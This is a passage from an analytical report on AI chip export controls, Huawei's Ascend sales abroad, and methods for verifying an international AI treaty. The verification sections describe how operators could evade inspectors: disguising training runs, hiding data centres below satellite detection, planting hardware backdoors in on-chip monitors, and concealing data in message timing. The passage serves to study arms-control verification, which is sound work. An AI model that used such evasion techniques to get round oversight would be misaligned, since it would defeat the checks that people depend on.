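In October Beijing announced a much broader rule, similar to the foreign direct product rule. It would have covered some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year. Washington in turn suspended a new rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Each government had used a chokepoint and found that the other could retaliate with one of its own.

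China's success also gave the United States a reason to end its dependence. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs an American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But replacing a dominant supplier is slow. Japan began looking for other sources after China held back rare-earth shipments in 2010, and more than a decade later it still bought about 60 per cent of its supply from China, down from about 90 per cent. A supplier that uses its leverage may therefore keep much of it for years.

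### What can outsiders learn about Chinese-made chips?

Some people argue that the United States should keep selling chips to China partly because it would otherwise lose sight of China's AI industry. But outsiders already know a fair amount about chips that no American company sold:

| Evidence | What it reveals | If China made everything itself |
|---|---|---|
| Customs data and foreign suppliers' accounts | Machines, materials and memory entering China | Would mostly disappear |
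| Chinese companies' filings | Sales, investment and sometimes total capacity | Would continue unless Beijing restricted them |
| Satellite images | New factories, data centres and power lines | Would continue |
| Dismantled products | Chip design, process node and the origin of parts | Would continue for products outsiders can get |

Each kind of evidence leaves out something important. Cambricon has to publish its revenue because its shares trade in Shanghai, but Huawei is not listed and does not say how many accelerators it makes. SMIC reports its total capacity but not how many advanced chips it produces. In 2025 the Financial Times used satellite images to identify three chip factories in Shenzhen that it linked to Huawei, but such images cannot show whether 35 or 70 per cent of a factory's chips work. Dismantling a product can establish who made a part, as when TechInsights found a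 TSMC processor inside a Huawei accelerator, but not how many more of those parts there are.

The resulting estimates are rough, as the conflicting figures for China's output in 2025 show, but the two estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips also differ by about a factor of two. Because the chips are American, Washington has a reliable count of how many Nvidia made, but not of how many China has. It knows more about legal sales, including roughly how many licensed H200s have gone to Chinese buyers, though not what those buyers do with them.

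Much of the best evidence about Huawei's production has come from its foreign inputs. Analysts estimated how many accelerators the company could finish by counting imported memory stacks. Once China's CXMT makes the memory instead, they will also have to estimate CXMT's output and yield. Analysts can count imported lithography machines too, and the foreign engineers who service them can see how heavily a factory uses them. The MATCH Act's servicing ban would make SMIC's machines harder to keep running, but it would also end those visits.

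## Do other countries adopt the denied rival's technology?

Huawei has tried to sell its Ascend accelerators abroad since at least 2025. By late August 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed a completed export, according to Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026). Chinese AI models have spread much further than the chips, because anyone can run the models on American chips.

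### Reasons to buy, and reasons not to

A government may turn to the denied rival because it offers a lower price or a loan. Chinese state banks, for example, offered loans to several buyers of Chinese satellites. The technology consultancy theCUBE Research considers finance decisive in Egypt's case. Egypt owes more than $165 billion abroad and has doubled its currency swap line with China.

Other governments worry about needing American permission. AI chips bound for Egypt have needed US approval since 2023, and the November 2026 rule on remote access added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. A buyer that gets its licence today may still want a second supplier in case Washington changes its mind. Brazil is building one supercomputer with Chinese technology and another with American technology, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US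 counters* (Stan, 2026).

Most third countries can still buy from Nvidia, so they compare Huawei's Ascend chips with much faster ones rather than with having none. A foreign buyer would also have to find programmers who know Huawei's software. Huawei sent its own engineers to help large Chinese customers, and a small government project abroad would probably need the same help.

### What happened to Huawei's telecoms networks

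Huawei's mobile networks spread widely before Washington restricted the company. Huawei sold good equipment cheaply, and in 2009 the state-owned China Development Bank offered Huawei's customers up to $30 billion in credit. One widely repeated estimate is that Huawei built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks.

Early 5G equipment had to work closely with the 4G equipment already on the mast, so an operator with Huawei's 4G had good reason to buy its 5G too. This lock-in favoured Huawei, whereas in AI it favours Nvidia.

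Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and Sweden did the same in 2020. The United States has set aside nearly $5 billion to help small operators replace Chinese equipment. Germany agreed with its operators in 2024 to remove Huawei from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, but let the operators keep Huawei's antennas.

In January 2020 Britain resisted American pressure and let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed. British security officials concluded that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar components whose safety they could not vouch for. In July the government banned new purchases from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. It expected the change to cost up to £2 billion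 and to delay 5G by two to three years. The chip restrictions therefore brought about a ban that diplomatic pressure alone had not, although some members of the governing party had also been pressing for one.

The countries that removed Huawei were mostly rich American allies that could afford to buy from Ericsson or Nokia instead. Much of Africa, the Gulf and South-East Asia kept buying from Huawei. Malaysia has used both Western and Chinese suppliers, with Ericsson building its first 5G network and Huawei and ZTE supplying the second. In 2024 Huawei was still the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, with about 30 per cent of the market.

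Countries that bought the technology did not necessarily learn to make it. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that Huawei's training and manufacturing projects in Algeria and Egypt won over officials but passed on little technology.

### The American warning against using Ascend chips

A buyer of Ascend chips also risks breaking American law, even if neither the buyer nor the seller is American. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (13 May 2025) gives the Commerce Department's reasoning.

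BIS presumes that the foreign direct product rule covers advanced Chinese chips, because their makers use American technology. It also thinks somebody probably broke the rule by designing or making the chips without a licence. General Prohibition 10, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), forbids people to buy, finance, transport, service or use an item if they know of such a violation.

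"Know" here includes being aware that something is highly probable, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* explains. By publishing its suspicions, BIS made it much harder for a buyer to plead ignorance. The prohibition applies to foreigners as well as Americans, and the usual licence exceptions are unavailable, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*.

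BIS named only the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but Freshfields' *BIS guidance targets PRC advanced computing integrated circuits* points out that the guidance covers any Chinese chip above the American performance limits. The newer 950DT does 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of:

2,000 × 4 = 8,000

The main limit is 4,800, so the warning should apply to the 950DT as well.

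BIS originally said that using Huawei's AI chips "anywhere in the world" could violate US rules. It dropped those words during a dispute with Beijing but did not change the prohibition itself. As of September 2026, no government had openly refused to comply, according to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. Washington would struggle to prosecute a foreign government, but it could put the company running that government's data centre on the Entity List. That would seriously hurt a company that also needs American chips and software.

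### Has anyone bought Ascend chips?

| Buyer | Chips | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf and South-East Asia | A couple of thousand, not Huawei's best | 2025 | No completed sale |
| Malaysia | 3,000 "units" | May 2025 | Announced, then retracted a day later |
| Latin America | Ascend 950s in Huawei's own cloud | June 2026 | Under study, no timetable |
| Egypt | 2,008 | August 2026 | Bid submitted, no winner announced |
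| Malaysia | 910Cs, number unknown | September 2026 | Under evaluation, nothing signed |

Malaysia's first announcement came less than a week after the American guidance, when a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would use Huawei's AI servers "at national scale". David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, publicly cited this as proof that Chinese technology was arriving, and Teo's office withdrew her remarks without explanation (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, 2025).

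In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for an AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which is meant to keep sensitive government data in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The government considers the choice purely commercial, according to a person quoted in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026). If it feared American retaliation, it would have reason to say this whatever its motives were.

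Huawei's Egyptian bid is more detailed, offering 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for serving models. Huawei promised to finish the work in 12 months. The data centres would handle military, surveillance and other government work, according to Alhurra, an Arabic news outlet founded by the US government. Huawei's partner is iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company on the Entity List, and their proposal includes using a national population database to recognise people and vehicles.

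The State Department asked Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to consider a rival bid before President Xi's visit to Cairo on 1 September. A week after he arrived, Vodafone Business, the African company Cassava Technologies and Egypt's Elsewedy Electric agreed to build an AI data centre with Nvidia technology. *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026) gives its initial capacity as 20 megawatts. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) gives 200 megawatts for what appears to be the same project, so 20 may be only the first stage.

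Even the smaller figure dwarfs Huawei's offer. Suppose Egypt got 2,008 of the 950DTs, each doing 2 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300:

2,008 × 2 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 300 B300s

If a B300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 20 megawatts would power 10,000 of them.

Egypt could end up with both Nvidia and Huawei technology, because Cassava's Nvidia project will rent out computing power commercially, while Huawei bid for a government tender whose result Egypt has not announced. None of the three companies that signed the Nvidia deal is American, so it is unclear how much American diplomacy contributed to it. Still, by late September Egypt's communications ministry was preparing a wider agreement with Nvidia on computing, training and start-ups (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*).

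Lee describes Chinese technology deals in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as "broader" than they are "deep". Chinese companies have signed dozens of agreements there since 2018, many for surveillance and smart-city systems. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture. By contrast, in November 2025 the US government authorised Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

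Huawei may rent out the chips in Latin America through its own cloud service rather than sell them. Mark Chen, who heads that business, would not give a date because the 950 series was still in the early stages of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Renting would let cautious customers try the chips without buying them or learning to maintain them.

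### Is demand or supply the limit?

Huawei could easily fill the small orders. The 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid are about 0.13 per cent of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. In 2025, according to Stan, Huawei offered foreign buyers only its second-best chip because it was making too few 910Cs. But an order that size would have been a tiny part of that year's output too, so Huawei was probably choosing to serve Chinese customers first.

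A deal on the scale of the Gulf's would be a different matter. To match the arithmetic speed of 35,000 B300s, Huawei would need:

35,000 × 13.5 ÷ 2 ≈ 236,000 of its 950DTs

That is almost three-quarters of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, and DeepSeek alone wants half of them. Chinese developers will need even more domestic chips in 2027 if the remote-access rule stops them from using foreign data centres.

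So weak demand and American pressure explain better than short supply why Huawei has not completed even a small sale abroad, though short supply does rule out large ones. Until China can make much more high-bandwidth memory, supply will probably be the main limit on how much Chinese AI compute is installed abroad. Beijing could still decide to give up chips at home for a few showcase projects abroad. It has already accepted domestic shortages for political reasons by holding back Nvidia's H200s.

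### Chinese models spread without Chinese chips

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, in the year to August 2025. American models accounted for slightly less. In November 2025 a Singaporean government programme built its latest model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen instead of Meta's Llama.

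Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek is free, which matters most where few people can pay for a subscription. Heavy use of Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash during its anonymous test on international platforms is further evidence of demand in 2026. The download and usage figures are imprecise because automated systems may download the same model many times, and nobody can count how often people use a copy on a private server.

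A downloaded model creates less dependence than a chip does. Its developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot take back the old one, and the user can run it on Nvidia hardware. But Zhipu's test served those foreign users from Chinese chips, which shows that people abroad can come to rely on chips their countries never imported.

If developers designed Chinese models to run best on Huawei's Ascend chips, the models could eventually help sell those chips. For now, DeepSeek's software also supports Nvidia's chips, so a government that likes DeepSeek's models has little reason to switch to Chinese hardware.

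### The American AI Exports Program

The US government is responding by trying to make American technology easier to buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. A foreign government without much expertise could then buy a working system from one group of companies, much as it can from Huawei.

By July 2026 companies had submitted 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned that they lacked the staff for the work. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that in November the department chose 33 groups of companies, including one with Salesforce, and promised to prioritise their export applications. The programme is now called American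 SI Exports, because the administration refers to AI as "Super Intelligence".

Companies chosen for the US AI exports programme still have to make sales. They could apply for support with particular foreign deals only from 30 November, according to 新浪网's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), so the programme has had almost no time to produce results. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A fair assessment would look at countries where Huawei had a realistic chance, such as Egypt, rather than at total exports.

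Faster licences would remove one reason to prefer Huawei, but buyers would still have to worry that Washington could revoke them. The department announced the 33 groups around the time it imposed the new licence requirement on Malaysia and Brazil, where Huawei is looking for customers.

### What a third country's choice would mean for later controls

If the United States stopped selling chips to a country that relied on Nvidia, the chips already there would keep working, but the country could not expand its data centres or easily replace failed parts. A country that used Huawei's Ascend chips would face the same risk from Beijing, so it would gain independence from Washington but still not be self-reliant.

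Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model suggests that even a modest alternative can greatly weaken a dominant supplier if a medium-sized country can get by with it. How much is enough depends on what the country wants to do. The equivalent of 300 B300s could run a government's chatbots or help its police search video, but leading developers train models on many thousands of chips. If Egypt bought Huawei's system, later American controls could still keep Egypt from training a leading model but would do little to stop police surveillance.

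The United States can also deter Huawei's foreign customers indirectly by making them doubt that Huawei can keep supplying them, as it did in Britain. This works only while Huawei's Ascend chips depend on foreign memory and chipmaking machines. If China replaced those inputs and had chips to spare, the United States and its allies could no longer limit other countries' supply unless China also restricted its exports.

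## Which methods of verifying an AI agreement need a shared chip supply chain?

The few suppliers that can cut a country off from AI chips can also help inspectors count its chips. If China made its own chips from start to finish, inspectors would lose that help, and some methods of checking that each party keeps an agreement would fail or need rebuilding. Other methods work no matter who made the chips, but only if the country lets inspectors in.

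### Two proposed agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fear that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. People could keep running existing models.

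Inspectors can enforce such a limit only if they know where the chips are. Each country would therefore have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Smaller clusters would be too slow to matter much. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the banned amount in:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 62 million seconds, or about two years

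Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, and the draft cites CoCom as a precedent. Even between members, equipment sales would need consent from both the United States and China, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check how each country regulates advanced AI, and only countries that passed could import the best chips. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China. He concedes that the scheme would encourage excluded countries to smuggle chips or build their own supply chains, but replies that American export controls already do so. That is a fair answer for China, but a weaker one for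 countries such as Saudi Arabia, which can still get American chips and would have a new reason to worry about losing them.

No government has adopted either proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of such agreements into three tasks: stopping owners from misusing monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips.

### Tracking new chips

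Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could declare a chip broken and then secretly repair it. Belfield thinks a registry of chips and their owners could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

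Tracking chips is practical because few firms make them or the key components and equipment they require. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only ASML sells EUV lithography machines. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, measures concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC holds 90 per cent of it, and HBM scores 4,174. By contrast, Belfield notes that each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

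Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new chips today, since in the worst case they could halt production at a handful of factories. But they can halt a factory only if its host government agrees. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects tracking to become much harder if the supply chain spreads. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty, which mentions China's emerging supply chain only briefly.

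Some of the proposed checks already fail to cover that supply chain. Inspectors at TSMC would learn nothing about chips made by SMIC, and a count of EUV machines would miss SMIC, which uses only DUV machines. The draft treaty suggests identifying AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM, but Huawei's Ascend 950PR appears to use a cheaper kind of memory.

A second complete supply chain would therefore need its own inspectors in its processor, memory and packaging plants. They would have to count finished chips, because a count of wafers reveals little unless they also know the yield. Small errors would matter. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal about 880,000 H100s. If 1 per cent went missing and someone assembled them into one cluster, it could reach the treaty's limit in about 32 hours:

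10²⁴ ÷ (8,800 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 114,000 seconds

Inspectors would also lose an independent set of records. When a Chinese company buys Nvidia chips, TSMC and the memory makers have production records that the Chinese government does not control, and inspectors can compare these with what the buyer declares. If the supply chain were entirely Chinese, all the records would belong to companies subject to the government being inspected.

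### Watching declared chips

Once chips are in a declared data centre, inspectors can count them and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any chips. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Training tends to draw steady power and move a lot of data between chips, so software can often recognise it from outside measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a test in which software identified training correctly 95 per cent of the time. But nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to disguise their work.

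Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group would have fast connections, but the links out of the group would carry only enough data for a chatbot's answers. Training across groups would be very slow, because the chips have to keep exchanging large updates to the model. The scheme needs only minor changes to existing equipment. However, researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. One model, INTELLECT-1, was trained on scattered chips that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

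A more direct check is to run some of the declared work again. The operator saves snapshots during training and immediately gives inspectors a hash of each one, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors later pick stretches of the work at random, repeat them and see whether the results match. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks will catch at least one is:

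1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 0.1 per cent of the records false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding one, however many records there are.

The declared work must also account for nearly all of the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit in about 28 hours. If inspectors could not explain 1 per cent of its computing time over a year, the missing 3.65 days would be enough for three banned training runs.

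Operators will not want to hand their models and data to a rival's inspectors, so the repeat runs need a computer cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". A separate Chinese supply chain would make it even harder, because different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation. The cluster would probably need Huawei chips to check work done on Huawei chips.

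If none of these methods gives enough assurance, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors check that they stay off. This works no matter who made the chips, but the owner cannot use them.

### Why on-chip checks require trust in the maker

Under some proposals, the chips would monitor themselves. A small security processor beside each AI chip could count its operations, sign reports about its work, or stop the chip if its owner did not regularly renew its licence. These devices could in theory replace many inspectors. But Ansari, who rates 20 kinds of hardware control, finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread.

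Owners might try to tamper with the devices, but Ansari thinks even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. He is more worried about a flaw that someone adds during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would have it. The maker could use such a flaw to falsify reports from its own chips, or to spy on or disable a rival's.

Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines give both sides reason to worry about rigged hardware, and Beijing has already raised the possibility of a backdoor in Nvidia's H20. Washington would be just as reluctant to rely on a Huawei chip's own count of its operations. Testing the finished chips would not settle the matter, because no single technique can rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary, according to a survey cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś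 et al., 2026).

In *Part III* of a series on these devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose several remedies. Rival countries could design the security processor together and make each other justify every choice. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock itself if the two disagreed, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to compromise it. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Both sides would still have to trust the case around the processors, though each could build its own case, with one placed inside the other.

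Inspectors from both sides could also watch production and take random devices apart. Suppose someone slips 1,000 compromised devices into production and inspectors examine one device in every thousand. The chance that they pick at least one of the bad ones is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

With 5,000 bad devices it rises to more than 99 per cent, assuming that a close examination always reveals the flaw.

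Joint inspection would therefore let two rival supply chains make chips that both sides trust, as long as each side opened its factories to the other. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical device could stop a country with its own chip industry from leaving out the security processors.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by monitoring the building instead of the chip. In their design, every data cable into or out of the data centre passes through a gateway, which records hashes of all the traffic and sends only those hashes to the inspectors. A passive optical splitter gives an identical copy of that signal to the operator, who can confirm that it contains no secrets. If inspectors later ask about part of the traffic, the operator has to produce data that matches the hash and show that declared work accounts for it. The gateway also alters the timing of messages and some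 of their technical details, because an operator might hide information in them.

This system doesn't require both sides to trust any one processor, and it would work equally well with Nvidia and Huawei chips. The engineers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team for a few months. The system would not stop secret training inside the building, but it would make the finished model hard to send out through the cables. It also relies on inspectors to check that the building has no other connections, and it cannot detect chips in an undeclared building.

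### Finding hidden chips

Sales records and company documents can reveal who owns most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten report, researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They attribute another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has traced far fewer chips, only 15 per cent, to the buildings that house them, although it looked only for large sites.

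Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of around 2,000 square metres, which would need an unusually large array of cooling towers for its size. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But 1,000 chips can use the sort of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

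Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centres above about 10 megawatts, based on a single analysis in which software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure holds only if nobody is hiding the site. If a government is trying to hide one, they think inspectors could not rule out a secret facility with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

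Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. Under the draft treaty, even 1,000 H100s, well below what satellites reliably detect, could complete a banned training run in 12 days. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which 10,000 H100s would need about three years to reach. But a high limit would not stay adequate for long. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would need only about 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

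Electricity records are another source, if the host country's power companies share them. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that it is not a disguised data centre. Data centres using less efficient chips, such as Huawei's, would be easier to find because they need more power and cooling for the same work.

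If inspectors track all new chips, they have to find the hidden ones only once, when a country joins the agreement. Any they miss will become outdated within a few years. But an untracked factory would keep supplying new untracked chips, so inspectors would have to keep searching. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centres, partly because such sites may be hard to detect and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A second supply chain would weaken the case for tracking chips, because inspectors would have more to monitor.

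### What each method needs

| Method | Mainly needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Following chips from factory to data centre | Suppliers who cooperate | Misses factories outside the shared supply chain |
| Sales records and chip registries | Suppliers who cooperate | Lose track of smuggled and resold chips |
| On-chip counters, licences and location checks | Suppliers who cooperate | The maker could have hidden a flaw |
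| Inspectors and cameras | Access from the host state | Cover only sites that inspectors know about |
| Power and network measurements in data centres | Access from the host state | Operators may disguise training |
| Re-running declared work | Access from the host state | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Gateways that record hashes of traffic | Access from the host state | Cannot find undeclared chips |
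| Switching chips off | Access from the host state | The owner loses the use of them |
| Electricity records and aircraft | Access from the host state | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Satellites | Neither | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Spies, whistleblowers and public documents | Neither | Small projects leave fewer traces |

The categories overlap because a supplier also needs its own government's permission to cooperate. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty that China helped to lead. The draft treaty would therefore copy the existing arrangement that lets international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

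If a country had its own supply chain, other countries would largely lose the use of supplier-based methods there. Their inspectors could still use these methods in its factories, but only with its permission. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. Generous access could therefore also replace much of what foreign suppliers now provide.

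A state that needs imports has a strong reason to grant such access. The Soviet Union let Western engineers into its computer rooms in the 1970s because it wanted the computers, and Belfield's agreement would offer a similar exchange. A state that made its own chips would need another reason, such as fear of what its rivals were building. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a reason in 1987, when they agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, each let the other's inspectors watch former missile factories. The inspectors stayed outside the gates and could weigh or x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Checking a chip factory would require much closer access, because chips are small and an AI chip can look much like any other chip from the outside.

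## Would enforcing an AI agreement by denial put AI development out of inspectors' reach?

Cutting off a country's chip supply could hide its AI development from inspectors, but only if the country made its own chips and stopped letting inspectors in. China can already make its own, so whether its AI development became hidden would depend mainly on whether it kept admitting inspectors after a cut-off.

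### The argument, premise by premise

The case against using denial as a penalty runs as follows:

1. When a state breaks the agreement, the other members cut off its chips.
2. The state makes its own chips instead.
3. Nobody enters those chips in a registry.
4. The state no longer needs foreign chips, so it has no reason to admit inspectors.
5. The other members can no longer see what AI the state is developing.

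Chip denial is one of several penalties in the draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its Executive Council could also order extra monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so China could block a finding against itself. If Washington thought China was cheating, it would have to act alone or with its allies, probably through export controls much like today's. Those already keep the best chips and EUV machines out of China, and Beijing is holding back many of the H200s that Washington has allowed. A further cut-off would mostly deprive China of memory, materials and servicing for older machines.

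A country denied chips is likely to make its own only if it already has a chip industry to expand. China has one, and its plans to expand it are older than the controls. Egypt or Saudi Arabia could hardly start one from nothing. India needed about 20 years to replace a rocket engine, which would be far too slow for chips. Countries without a chip industry would be more likely to smuggle or rent chips.

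Domestically made chips would escape the registry only if inspectors were not in the factories. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would be there, because members must halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. They would therefore already know SMIC's equipment, output and yields when a penalty began. That knowledge would go out of date if they had to leave, but it would still give them a starting point.

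Governments have accepted inspection to get imports, as the Soviet Union did in the 1970s. But a country may also accept it in order to inspect its rival in return, or because it fears what the rival would do if it could not check. The draft treaty lets members sabotage or even bomb AI facilities as a last resort, so a country that was keeping the rules would have good reason to let inspectors confirm it.

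Iran's experience shows how a penalty can lead a country to restrict inspectors' access. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra inspections in return for relief from most sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran ended the extra inspections in 2021, removed monitoring cameras in 2022 and suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. Because Iran made its own centrifuges, inspectors could not make up for the lost access by checking foreign suppliers' records. But the first major loss of access came more than two years after the sanctions returned, and until 2025 Iran still admitted inspectors under an older treaty.

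If China expelled inspectors, other countries would still have satellites, company filings and spies, which would reveal a programme of huge data centres. Whether they would reveal a violation depends on how much computing the violation takes.

### How far would denial have to cut production?

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system reaches about 300 petaflops with 384 Ascend 910C chips, or about 780 trillion operations a second for each chip. Suppose a country trains a model on 100,000 of these chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and uses 30 per cent of their theoretical speed:

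100,000 × 7.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 200 times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a new model, and 2,000 times its limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing one. The chips would pass the higher limit in about 12 hours. A rate of 30 per cent is realistic, since the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute reached 34 per cent on 910Cs after tuning its software. At the 12 per cent it got before tuning, the chips would take about 30 hours to pass the higher limit.

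| Ascend 910Cs | Operations in 100 days | Compared with the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 200 times |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10²⁴ | Twice |
| 500 | 1 × 10²⁴ | About equal |
| 100 | 2 × 10²³ | A fifth |

To prevent a violation, a cut-off would have to leave the country with fewer than about 500 of these chips, which together match about 390 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal about 880,000 H100s, so a cut-off would have to reduce that output by more than 99.95 per cent. Even without any foreign memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of about half a million H100s. A cut-off also would not remove the chips the country already has, and a country prepared to train for a whole year would need only about 140 chips.

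At this limit, then, denial could not stop China from breaking the agreement, but it could reduce how far China exceeded the limit. That matters if bigger training runs produce more dangerous models.

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The result is quite different at the top of that range, where a country would need about 495,000 Ascend 910Cs to do 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That equals about 390,000 H100s, so cutting Huawei's 2026 output by a little over half would prevent this if China had no other chips and could not train for longer. Neither condition holds today, but denial would still make breaking such a limit much harder.

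### Could outsiders find the factories and data centres?

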